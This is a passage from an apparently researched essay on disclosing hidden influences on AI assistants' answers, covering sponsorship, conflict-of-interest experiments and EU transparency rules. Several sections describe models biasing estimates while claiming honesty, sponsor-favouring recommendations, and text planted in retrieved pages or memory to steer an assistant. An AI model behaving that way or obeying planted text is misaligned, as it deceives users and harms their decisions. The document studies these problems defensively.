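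Their experiment also suggests that written reasoning can help people reject a wrong answer when the reasoning contradicts itself. Three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers did so. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by population figures that put the share at roughly half (about 213 million of 430 million). People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The two sets of questions may have differed in other ways, but some participants said they had rejected answers because of the contradictions.

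Seven in ten participants still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. These explanations were at most 180 words long, and Kim and colleagues warn that contradictions would be harder to find in long or technical text. A model's reasoning can run to thousands of words, so few people are likely to read it closely enough to notice a contradiction.

Biswas and Lin studied how people reply when a conversation record includes the model's reasoning. Such replies leaned towards disputing the answer in one collection and towards asking for evidence in the other. The collections contain different models and different kinds of users, which could easily explain the reversal. People may also use reasoning models for harder questions. Nobody knows which of these answers were right, so more disputes aren't evidence of better judgment.

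### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people form their own view first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such measures, which they called cognitive forcing, can reduce overreliance on AI. Biswas and Lin note that these measures require extra effort. Few people would want to write down their own answer before every question to a chatbot, but a short pause might be reasonable before choosing a pension fund.

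An easier change is to move the AI's contribution further down the page. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products for a friend. People rated each product after reading the seller's description, then again after each of two other sources, an AI summary of the customer reviews and four actual reviews. Half read the summary first, and the rest read the reviews first. The researchers edited each summary to be favourable or unfavourable and chose reviews that were all good or all bad, so the two sources often disagreed.

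A summary shifted people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, but by only 0.4 when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. Reviews that contradicted the summary shifted attitudes nearly twice as much as reviews that agreed with it. People therefore corrected their first impression when they were shown the reviews, though on a real shopping page they would have to scroll down to see them.

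These shifts measure influence rather than judgment, since neither the edited summaries nor the one-sided reviews gave a fair picture of the product. But the study also found that people often misjudge what persuaded them. They ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries by a wide margin. In 27.8% of cases, they ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had a larger effect on their intention to buy. They made the opposite mistake in only 4.8% of cases.

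Wang and colleagues conclude that people often rely on AI summaries without realising it. But some of these cases can be explained without assuming that people were unaware of the summary's influence. Someone who reads an unfavourable summary and then finds that the reviews agree will change her rating after the summary and have no reason to change it again after the reviews. She may still have found the reviews more helpful, since they gave her a reason to believe the summary. Participants also had to rank the sources, so those who put the summary last didn't necessarily find it unhelpful. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask users whether an assistant influenced them.

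### General disclaimers

The most common notice on an AI answer is a standard warning that it may be wrong. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. People's ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them did not differ significantly between the versions.

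Those ratings are hard to interpret. People who saw no disclaimer still rated a disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for people who saw the bold version, which means many of them can't have been reporting the effect of anything on the screen. Todkar also suggests that disclaimers can backfire by making an AI seem honest and aware of its limits, but the evidence is a few written comments, including one from a person who said the disclaimer had increased their confidence. The sample of 52 people was mostly male and mostly highly educated, and it was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. The backfire effect is plausible but needs testing in a larger experiment.

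No passage in that experiment was a known error, so it couldn't show whether disclaimers help people catch mistakes.

### When extra information exposes an error

The studies that measured only trust can't tell us whether a display improved anyone's judgment, and trust and judgment sometimes moved in different directions.

| What people saw or used | Effect on trust or ratings | Effect on discrimination |
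|---|---|---|
| Citations (Ding and colleagues) | Higher, even for random ones | Not measured |
| Links to sources (Kim and colleagues) | Higher | Better by 16 points |
| Explanations (Kim and colleagues) | Much higher | No clear change |
| Notes on weaknesses (Łajewska and Balog) | Shifted towards the better answer | Better, in a very small sample |
| An AI with a memory (Akbulut and colleagues) | No clear change | Too uncertain to tell |
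| AI summaries (Wang and colleagues) | Ranked below reviews | Not measured |
| General disclaimers (Todkar) | No clear change | Not measured |

A display can help people catch errors only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. A contradiction is the clearest example. In Kim and colleagues' materials, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction and none of the 12 for right answers did, so a reader who found one could be certain that Theta was wrong. Finding none reduced the chance of an error only from 50% to 43%, because nine of the 21 explanations without a contradiction supported wrong answers. Fluent reasoning with no visible mistake is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, even though people find it persuasive.

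Users also have to be able to recognise a problem in what they are shown. They can spot a wrong guess about their gender immediately, but to spot a bad source they have to open it and know enough to judge it. A link to ten pages of small print may not help them, even if it contains the decisive fact.

Sponsored answers are especially difficult to judge because they may contain no errors. If a sponsor's payment put the Harbour Hotel at the top of the list, a link to the hotel's website would confirm its price and swimming pool, and an explanation would give true reasons for staying there. Both would make the recommendation more convincing, but the traveller would learn more from the price of a similar unsponsored hotel.

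## Who can turn a disclosure to their own advantage?

When a travel site tells a customer that a hotel paid for its place in the answer, the site can promote the hotel harder, a fraudster can copy the notice, and a competing hotel can study it. The best evidence on how the disclosing party reacts comes from experiments on human advisers with conflicts of interest. In some of these experiments, disclosure left the people being advised worse off.

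### Advisers who exaggerate after a warning

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students play a game with six jars of coins. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer their guesses were to its value. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that every jar held between $10 and $30, and sent an estimator a written suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. For half of the advisers who gained from high guesses, a note in large bold type under the suggestion revealed this incentive.

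Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
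| Average error of a guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, but estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more, too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Advisers earned more with disclosure and estimators earned less, though both differences narrowly missed statistical significance.

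Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they hear (strategic exaggeration). They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned (moral licensing).

Students tended to undervalue the coins, which complicates the result because inflated advice was often closer to the truth than honest advice. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but estimators still did worse because their individual guesses missed by more, some too high and others too low.

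The team's next experiment, in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, avoided this problem by using houses that had sold for $175,000 to $200,000. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 on average when their incentive was secret and $255,394 when they had to write it out by hand. The paper's entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one repeat, by Sunita Sah in 2019, as successful. But Sah found little or no effect on the people receiving the advice, so the exaggeration seems better established than the harm to the people advised.

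Other experiments found no exaggeration. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and advisers did not think deception was more acceptable after a warning. In some studies, disclosure made advisers more honest. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of these and argues that they made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback exposed anyone who had gone outside it. In another, listeners could punish bad advice, and the system always penalised the guilty adviser.

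Cain was defending his own earlier findings, but the argument is good and applies to assistants. A travel site that promotes the Harbour Hotel can nearly always say that the hotel is perfectly nice.

### The pressure to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also make people feel obliged to the adviser. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) let people choose between two die rolls for small prizes. Roll A had better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. Each person first received advice from a stranger. In most pairs, the stranger would win something only if the person they advised chose roll B.

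When the adviser kept this secret, 42% of people chose the worse roll, compared with 76% when the adviser had to disclose it. People who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt more uncomfortable turning it down and more pressure to help the adviser. In a second experiment with more valuable prizes, the share choosing the worse roll rose from 30% to 75%.

*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes the same effect among ferry passengers. A man offered passengers who completed a survey a choice between $5 and a lottery ticket that was worth less on average. Without a recommendation, 8% took the ticket. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did.

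The pressure eases when someone other than the adviser discloses the conflict. In a third die-roll experiment, 75% of people chose the worse roll when the adviser revealed the conflict in person, compared with 53% when they read about it in their instructions. Sah reports that letting people reconsider after the adviser had left also helped.

The Cleveland Clinic tried third-party disclosure by sending patients a letter before their appointment if their doctor had financial ties to industry worth $20,000 or more. In a trial with about 1,900 patients, 57% of those sent this letter knew about the conflict afterwards, but the group's trust in their doctors was no different from that of patients who received an ordinary letter. Removing the pressure doesn't guarantee that people will use the information.

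A disclosure can also work as a recommendation. Sah and her colleagues studied recordings of more than 250 consultations in which men learned they had prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, 71% of patients later had surgery, compared with 26% of the others. Those surgeons may have differed in other ways, but a randomised experiment with video clips also found an effect, though a smaller one: the admission raised the share choosing surgery from 65% to 74%. The men who heard the admission had more confidence in the surgeon's expertise.

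### Which effects need a human adviser?

Users probably feel much less pressure to please an assistant. The ferry passengers had to refuse a man standing in front of them, but a user who skips a sponsored hotel decides in private and can change her mind. Some pressure might return if the assistant asked for her support or named a human travel agent who would lose a commission.

The expertise effect can occur in writing as well as in person. Sah also tested a blog post about an apartment website and found that readers were more persuaded when the blogger disclosed that the website had paid her. Fewer than half of those readers remembered the disclosure. A travel site could get a similar benefit by calling its sponsors "official partners", which discloses a relationship but makes it sound like a qualification.

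Moral licensing only affects someone with a conscience, but it could affect the employee who writes the system prompt. She might be more willing to tell the assistant to praise a mediocre hotel once a label warns customers about the instruction. Sah found that disclosure improved advice where professional norms put clients first and made it worse where they favoured profit. Doctors have a long-standing code that puts patients first, but people who write instructions for shopping assistants generally have no equivalent.

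To exaggerate strategically, an operator needs only an incentive and a way to measure sales. If a label reduces bookings at sponsored hotels, the operator can test stronger instructions to promote them until bookings recover. An auditor who tested the assistant before and after the label appeared could detect the change, but a customer who sees one answer could not.

The model itself may not exaggerate in this way unless someone tells it to. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models a number between 0 and 1 and asked each to send a message about it to a listener. The listener wanted to guess the number, but the model's payoff was highest if the guess was too high by a fixed amount, b. The models usually followed a simple rule:

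reported number = true number + b

If a hotel's true quality were 0.60 and b were 0.12, the model would report 0.72, and a listener who knew b could subtract it and recover the truth. Telling the models to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference. But when the prompt hinted at how to do it, the newer reasoning models could often send the vaguer, more strategic messages that economic theory predicts. The experiment didn't compare disclosed and undisclosed incentives, so it can't show how models react to disclosure. It does suggest why a sponsor label is hard to use. The customer learns from the label that b exists but not how large it is, and the operator can change b.

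### Conflicts that an adviser can refuse

Disclosure has worked much better when advisers could avoid conflicts of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, asked advisers to help strangers online estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When every adviser had to accept a conflict, disclosure backfired as before, raising the average overstatement from 29 dots to 92. The advisers never met the people they advised, so this effect doesn't depend on personal contact.

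In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a payment for accuracy and a potentially larger one for a high guess, which created a conflict of interest. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict, compared with 33% when they knew they would have to disclose it. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of listeners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons, and they earned less on average than those who accepted it.

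A disclosure rule might also discourage some operators from taking sponsors' money. Customers wouldn't have to read the notice for this to work, as long as operators expected someone to read it. But only a few dollars were at stake in the experiment, and a company that could earn a large commission may be harder to deter.

Listeners also trusted advisers more when the advisers disclosed that they had no conflict of interest. An honest operator can therefore gain customers by announcing that it has no sponsors, which gives a dishonest one a reason to make the same announcement.

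### How phishing sites adopted the padlock

Something similar happened to the browser padlock. Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* reports that about 5% of phishing sites had one in the third quarter of 2016, roughly 25% a year later, and 49% in the third quarter of 2018. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021) shows the share levelling off at about 83% around the start of 2021. All of these figures come from the security company PhishLabs.

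Phishers could easily get a padlock. APWG, an industry association, reports that 94.5% of the phishing sites' certificates were of the weakest kind, which requires only control of the web address and is often free. PhishLabs' *Abuse of HTTPS on Nearly Three-Fourths of All Phishing Sites* adds that encryption made fake sites look more legitimate and helped them avoid browser warnings. Some of the increase in encrypted phishing sites probably had little to do with deceiving visitors, since nearly the whole web was moving to encryption at the time.

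The value of a sign as evidence depends on how often honest and dishonest sites display it:

odds that a site is honest, given the sign = odds before × (share of honest sites with the sign / share of dishonest sites with it)

If half of honest sites had a padlock in 2016, compared with 5% of phishing sites, seeing one multiplied the odds that a site was honest by ten. PhishLabs found that by the third quarter of 2020, encryption was more common on phishing sites than on websites in general. A padlock was then, if anything, very slight evidence against a site, but many people still took it to mean that a site was trustworthy.

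The more expensive certificates, which displayed a company's name, resisted forgery far better. PhishLabs found only 11 phishing sites with such a certificate in early 2021, and all 11 were legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. But people hardly noticed the company name, as the Chrome experiment showed. Signs attract forgers when people trust them and they are cheap to copy, as was true of the padlock.

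### A "no sponsors" statement inside an answer

An assistant can write "I have no sponsors" because the claim is true, because the assistant is guessing, because the operator told it to, or because a web page it read contained that text. Users can't tell which from the sentence alone.

Models also claim to be impartial when they are biased. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for its most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all the world's giraffes. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was 40 million or less and to a bad one if it was higher. In the published summary of its reasoning, the model started at 54 million and repeatedly promised an honest answer while revising the number down to 36 million. Across many such questions, models' estimates moved towards whichever side of the threshold would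 fund the good cause.

Admitting a conflict of interest didn't remove the bias. When users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities to those considering investing in Anthropic, which develops Claude, than to those considering OpenAI. The models often mentioned the conflict but rarely acknowledged that it had affected their estimate.

The interface can instead display a notice that ordinary software produces from the operator's records of paid placements, outside the area where the model writes. The user still can't verify the notice on the screen, but an auditor can compare it with the records and, if they don't match, prove that the operator made a false statement. The operator would also need to stop the model from imitating the notice in its answers, since some people in the early phishing studies trusted pictures of padlocks on the page more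 than the browser's own padlock.

The 11 hacked sites show that even a genuine notice may not reveal tampering. Their certificates correctly identified the companies that owned them, but criminals had changed the contents. Similarly, "no sponsor paid for this answer" could be true of a recommendation that came from text planted in the assistant's memory.

### Complying in form

A company can comply with a disclosure rule and still tell its customers very little, for example by using vague wording. Cain's dissertation quotes a notice from the broker Charles Schwab saying that the firm, its employees, its directors or its consultants "may have" interests in the companies it discusses. Because such a notice is true whether or not those interests exist, it doesn't warn customers about any particular recommendation.

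Cain and Moore tested vague and precise warnings on 112 students who had to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States. The students first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another, while others learned which way. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the warnings significantly reduced this effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show that precise warnings protect people better, though they do have the advantage that an outsider can check whether they are true.

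A company can also choose the label that loses it the least money. On search ads, "paid" put more people off clicking than "sponsored" did. If a rule allows both, a company that tests them and keeps the more profitable one will use the weaker warning, even if no one there means to hide anything. The same process can make a label smaller or paler over time. OpenAI's change from "Sponsored" to "Ad" isn't evidence of this, because the company may have just wanted a shorter word.

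Operators can also benefit from choosing where a disclosure appears. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, discusses a long trial on an Asian car-selling site, where labelling review summaries as AI-generated increased early engagement but reduced later purchases. An operator with such results would want the label on the site's first pages and not near the checkout. Holtz doubts that the effect is general, partly because the trial compared so many versions, but operators can test for it on their own sites.

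Burying an influence is even easier. A panel could truthfully list 20 things that shaped an answer, such as the user's language and the date, with a hotel's payment in fourteenth place. A user who read three items at random would have a 15% chance of seeing the payment. Cain and Banker observe that fine print helps only the people who hide things in it.

Finally, a company can influence answers in a way that the disclosure rule doesn't cover. Cain warns that advisers may avoid the technical conditions that trigger disclosure, even when this is costly. The Cleveland Clinic's letters, for instance, did not cover a doctor who received $19,000. If a rule for assistants covered payments for placement, a hotel could buy "data services" from the travel site instead, and the site could favour hotels that bought them. If the rule covered system prompts, the operator could train the preference into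 the model. The operator could also leave the sponsored hotel's description unchanged and make the others sound dull. The subtler bookshop chatbot, which hid its aim, still steered people towards sponsored books.

Some companies and individuals won't comply at all. Sah and her colleagues examined more than 150,000 posts from leading fashion and beauty blogs and found a disclosure in only 346, or 0.2%. We can't know how many of the other posts needed one, but influential bloggers often get offers from companies.

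### Rivals and manipulators

Publishing an assistant's instructions also informs people who want to influence its answers. If hotels learn that a travel assistant favours free cancellation and high ratings, some will offer free cancellation and others will buy fake reviews. If the instructions describe how the assistant recognises planted text, manipulators can try to write text that doesn't fit the description.

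Secrecy gives only limited protection, because a determined competitor can cheaply ask the assistant thousands of questions and infer much of what is in its instructions. Ordinary users are unlikely to do this, so hiding the instructions keeps more from them than from a competitor. Secrecy is easier to justify for a detector's exact settings, which are of little use to a traveller. An operator could show those to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the general policy.

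Someone could also turn the warnings against a competitor. If an assistant flags answers that seem to contain planted promotion, a rival can plant clumsy praise for an honest hotel so that recommendations of it carry a warning. Sah notes that disclosure can lead people to disregard valuable advice, and the hotel would lose bookings even though the recommendation was sound.

False flags also make every other flag less believable. The hypothetical detector described earlier produced 585 flags in 10,000 answers, and 90 of those flags were correct. If rivals caused another 500 false flags, the share of correct flags would drop from 15% to 8%. Operators could reduce this risk by letting businesses contest a flag and by recording what triggered it. The record would also help investigators find whoever planted the text, although the praised hotel would be the obvious suspect at first.

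### Do watchdogs make better use of disclosures?

Many of these problems arise because customers see one answer at a time and have little reason to investigate it, but auditors, journalists and competitors can collect thousands. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), which measures how models steer advice towards their own opinions, argues for disclosure on this basis. One model it tested stated its own position in about half of its critical replies while still arguing for it. The paper predicts that such disclosures won't cancel a model's influence on users but will let everyone else measure it. It describes this as the only accountability available on moral questions that have no correct answer.

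Public records of payments to American doctors can be more useful to watchdogs than to patients. Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants could find their own doctor on the website where the news organisation ProPublica published such payments. A journalist, however, could use the records to compare the prescriptions of doctors who took money with those of doctors who didn't.

Expertise alone doesn't make people use a disclosure. Lab Manager's *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* covers an experiment in which scientific reviewers were told about authors' conflicts of interest, and most did not change their assessments. But each reviewer had to judge how a conflict had affected a single paper, which is close to the problem a traveller faces with a single recommendation.

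An auditor who can compare many answers has an easier task. If an assistant recommended hotels labelled as sponsored 60% of the time and similar unlabelled hotels 20% of the time, the difference would be hard to explain by anything other than sponsorship. But the auditor would need to see the labels, which appear in private conversations and may leave no public record. The labels would also need to be specific, because a notice that every hotel may have paid doesn't identify which ones to compare.

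Competitors have the strongest motive to investigate because they lose bookings to the sponsor, but they also have a motive to exaggerate what they find. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients and care about their reputations. Such competition is less reassuring for assistants, because a traveller who never finds out that she overpaid has no reason to switch assistants.

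Even a successful investigation comes too late for the people who received the distorted answers, though it may protect later customers if someone is willing to act on the findings. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure, and Sah notes that disclosure appeals to advisers because they can carry on much as before. Cain and Banker think the most serious danger may be that disclosure replaces efforts to reduce the conflicts themselves. For example, an operator that labels its sponsored hotels can keep collecting commission and tell a regulator that it has warned customers.

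## When should an influence be disclosed, and in what form?

Operators should not disclose every influence, even though notices are easy to add. Each notice leaves users with less attention for the next one, and some influences should not be in the assistant at all. An operator can avoid most useless notices by answering four questions in order.

1. Should the influence be there? If hardly any user would accept it after learning about it, the operator should remove it, and regulators may have to ban it. Promoting payday loans to people in financial trouble is an example. Maier and colleagues point out that someone in that position can't easily shop around, so neither education nor price-comparison sites would protect them.
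2. Does the operator know about it reliably? A log can show that a sponsor's line was in the system prompt, but only repeated runs can show what the line does. The notice should claim no more than the operator knows.
3. Could it change what the user decides? An instruction to write short paragraphs could not. For less obvious cases, the operator can run the model with and without the influence and compare the recommendations.
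4. Can the user do anything about it? If not, the operator should create an option, such as a fresh answer without the influence. Where that is impossible, a notice will mostly spread distrust.

The order matters because an operator that starts with the wording of a label may end up labelling something it should have deleted.

The form of disclosure depends on the stakes and on how often the notice would be wrong. A blocking warning suits a serious or irreversible harm, provided that false alarms are rare and the user has a safe option. A flag beside the answer suits an influence that could change an ordinary decision. Details on request are enough for influences that matter to few people, such as a rule about tone. The operator should keep a record for auditors in every case, because it takes none of the user's attention. For a model's slight preference for one hotel chain, the record may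 be the only useful form, since the preference could be detectable only across thousands of answers.

### Four cases

| Influence | Remove it? | Known reliably? | Could it change the decision? | Can the user act? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for recommending a hotel | Not necessarily | Yes, from payment records | Yes | Yes, by comparing hotels | Flag beside the hotel |
| Ban on naming competitors | No | Yes, from the system prompt | If the user is comparing products | Yes, by looking elsewhere | Flag on comparisons, otherwise details on request |
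| Old memory behind health advice | No | Its presence, but not whether it is still true | Yes | Yes, by correcting it | Block until the user confirms it |
| Suspicious text in a retrieved page | Yes | Only suspected | Not after removal | Usually no need | Record, with a flag or block in some cases |

Selling placement is a common way to fund a travel site, and many users would accept it if they knew about it. An instruction to make the other hotels sound dull is harder to defend. The chatbot in the bookshop experiment seemed to get much of its influence by making the alternatives sound dull, and a label on the sponsored hotel would not correct the descriptions of the others. The operator should delete the instruction and disclose the payment.

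The ban on mentioning competitors matters only for some questions. People expect a phone company's assistant to sell the company's own plans, and a customer asking about a bill loses nothing by not hearing about other companies. But a student who asks for the cheapest plan might miss a cheaper one elsewhere. The assistant could begin that answer with "This compares only our own plans", so the student knows to check other companies too. A price-comparison site with a similar ban would need the notice on every comparison, because its users expect it to cover the market. A notice would not excuse a false claim that the company's plan is the cheapest available.

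Suppose a woman asks which painkiller to take for a headache, and the assistant has a note from 2024 that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner. Ibuprofen can cause dangerous bleeding in people on warfarin, so the note should change the answer if it is still true. A button to "answer again without this" would be a mistake here, because it could produce dangerous advice if she still takes the drug. The assistant should ask first: "A saved note from 2024 says you take warfarin. Is that still true?" She can answer in a second, and more reliably than any log. The assistant should interrupt only for notes that could make advice dangerous. A note that she dislikes long answers only needs to be listed in the settings.

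The software should remove a suspicious passage and answer again rather than show the original answer with a warning. If the recommendation stays the same over a few runs, the software need only record this. If it changes, the user should get the new answer, perhaps with a line saying that the software ignored one page. Someone who asked for a summary of that page would want to know more, since hidden instructions to AI assistants reveal something about whoever wrote them. If an agent is about to send money or files after reading the page, the software should stop it until the user agrees. Dropping an innocent passage usually does little harm when other pages contain the same information, so the software can act on weaker evidence than it would need to accuse someone.

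### Wording for the paid hotel

A notice beside the recommended hotel might read:

> Harbour Hotel pays us, and we told this assistant to recommend it first. It costs $131 a night. Without paid placements, our best match for you is the Station Hotel at $94.

Two buttons would follow, "Compare all hotels" and "Answer again without paid placements".

The notice states the aim as well as the sponsor, and it includes the comparison a traveller would otherwise have to look up. The site usually can't know whether the payment changed this particular answer, so the notice doesn't claim that it did. The site's ordinary software should fill in the names and prices from its records, because the model might soften them or get them wrong.

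If Harbour Hotel is the best match anyway, the last sentence of the notice should read "It is also our best match without paid placements." This variation is the most important part of the design. A "Sponsored" label looks the same on good and bad recommendations, so it can only make travellers more or less wary of both. A notice that differs between them gives travellers a reason to accept the good ones and reject the bad ones. The site could cheat by choosing a poor alternative for the comparison, but an auditor could detect this by repeating the search.

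### How strong is the evidence for this design?

Disclosing the aim of an influence has the best experimental support, since people who saw a political chatbot's instructions changed their opinions half as much. But that trial measured only opinions, and the effect may differ for a traveller, who still has to book something. Disclosing the aim can also hurt operators with good intentions, because it made people judge the campaign more harshly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that chatbots could otherwise be an attractive way for governments to inform the public. Operators therefore have a reason to use plain words such as "pays us" and to avoid words such as "manipulates" unless they can back them up.

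The evidence for placing the notice beside the affected passage comes from experiments with email links and sponsored articles. These are fairly close comparisons, because in both, people had to connect a message with one item on a busy page. Placing it there also limits the damage if the notice makes people suspicious, since a reader who distrusts a hotel recommendation may still trust the museum opening hours in the next paragraph.

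The evidence for offering an action is more indirect. Changing the request clearly changes what a model recommends, but that doesn't show that travellers would press a button to change it. The button also has to make the right change. GPT-5.1 favoured sponsors more when researchers ordered it to serve only the customer, so the software should delete the sponsor's line and add the traveller's own criteria instead of a general order to be fair.

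Research on habituation and false alarms implies that an assistant should rarely interrupt users. An operator could enforce this with a limit, for example two blocking warnings per user per month outside emergencies. If a detector would exceed that limit, its designers would have to make it more selective or use flags instead of blocking warnings in some cases. The number two is arbitrary, but a limit would at least force designers to compare interruptions.

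Some users will prefer to ask what influenced an answer. Gausen and colleagues argue that an assistant should say it is an AI whenever someone asks directly, and that developers should build this into the model, because a company that deploys the model can leave a label off the screen. The same approach would suit questions about payment, except that the answer has to come from the operator's records, because a model can't learn in training which hotels paid last week.

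### Protecting people who don't read notices

Software can save users' attention by predicting when a piece of information would help them. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, base this prediction on the following quantity, which they estimate separately for each case:

value of information = chance of a wrong decision without it − chance of a wrong decision with it

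They prove that the best policy is to show the information only where this value is positive and, if there is a limit on how often the software can show it, where the value is largest. Suppose travellers choose the worse hotel 40% of the time without a notice and 25% of the time with one. The notice then has a value of 15 percentage points. If a notice on recipes raised bad choices from 5% to 6%, perhaps by discouraging people from choosing good recipes, its value would be −1 point and the software should leave it out.

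One of their tests used 1,000 emails that people had classified as legitimate or fraudulent, with or without a program's prediction. Showing the prediction on every email lowered people's accuracy from about 79% to 76%. The researchers estimated that a policy that showed it on at most 30% of emails would have raised accuracy to about 81%. Showing it on the emails that were hardest for the program to classify never led to higher accuracy than showing no predictions, because extra information doesn't necessarily help in difficult cases.

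They then ran two live experiments with 545 people, who each classified 20 emails or 20 noisy photographs. Some people saw the program's prediction when the software chose to show it, while others decided when to request it. The software's choices led to higher accuracy on photographs (80% against 77%) but not on emails (82% against 83%). One reason may be that people trust help more when they have asked for it. People followed 96% of the predictions they requested and 85% of those shown unasked, counting only the emails the software would have picked.

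These gains are modest, and the information was a prediction of the right answer, which is more useful than a warning that a sponsor has paid. A travel site would also need records of what users chose with and without a notice, and which recommendations were bad. Few operators have these records. The main lesson that carries over is that software should decide where to show a notice based on how it affects users' decisions, rather than on how suspicious an answer looks.

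Users can also protect themselves by changing the request. Maier and colleagues tested a sentence that asks for a neutral table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, and it nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. Across 1,000 pairs of trials on open-weight models, it removed a sponsored recommendation 465 times and introduced one six times. The highest remaining rate of sponsored recommendations was 8%, on a small IBM model. Users can save the sentence in the assistant's settings so they don't have to add it to each request.

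Telling the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors worked slightly less well. The rate was 3.7% across the open-weight models, but 13% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers suggest follows system prompts unusually closely. On GPT-4o, the price rule alone left the rate at 13%, while the full sentence brought it to zero, so the table seems to help some models.

The researchers also tested a system prompt that told GPT-4o to serve only the customer, which reduced its rate from 45% to 26%. They conclude that a user can do better with one sentence than an operator can by rewriting the system prompt. The comparison is not quite fair, because the operator's version did not include the price rule. An honest operator could put the user's sentence in the system prompt and protect every customer, including those who have never heard of sponsored recommendations.

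A price rule works well for flights because two flights at similar times are nearly the same product. The same rule might send every hotel guest to the cheapest room, even if it is beside a motorway. The researchers did not test any of the sentences on the payday loans, where the user needed someone to question whether they should borrow at all. A dishonest operator could also try to defeat such sentences by telling the assistant to ignore them, and developers generally train models to put the operator's instructions first.

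### What the law requires operators to show

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. It also covers machine-readable marks on generated content, labels on deepfakes and some published text, and notices about emotion recognition. It does not mention sponsors, system prompts or memories.

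The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made many changes to the AI Act in July but left the duty to tell people about AI unchanged. It gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Companies that break Article 50 risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

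The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the article. Their advice on form agrees with much of the research. A notice in the terms of use or under layers of menus does not count, nor does a vague line such as "Services on this website use AI". The guidelines recommend placing notices near the box where people type or read, and they warn against "banner blindness". One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings such as health and financial advice.

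One notice at the start works for a fact that never changes, such as that the assistant is an AI. A hotel's payment affects only some answers, so a traveller would need to see it disclosed with those answers. According to the guidelines, the duty to disclose is meant to help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust, but in the experiments on persuasion, AI labels did not change how easily people were persuaded.

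The guidelines go further for AI agents, which should disclose the person on whose behalf they act. An agent negotiating with a landlord, for example, should tell the landlord which tenant it represents. This rule probably wouldn't require a travel site's agent to name a hotel that paid for a recommendation, because the agent is acting for the site or the traveller. It still implies that people ought to know whose interests an agent serves.

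Political advertising has stricter rules. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, Regulation 2024/900 requires political ads to carry a label and the sponsor's name. If the advertiser used personal data to target people, those people must also be told the main targeting criteria and the logic behind them. The regulation does not cover AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend it as a model for disclosing what a persuasive chatbot is meant to achieve. Since such a disclosure depends on what the operator reports, they want it to be legally binding and open to audit.

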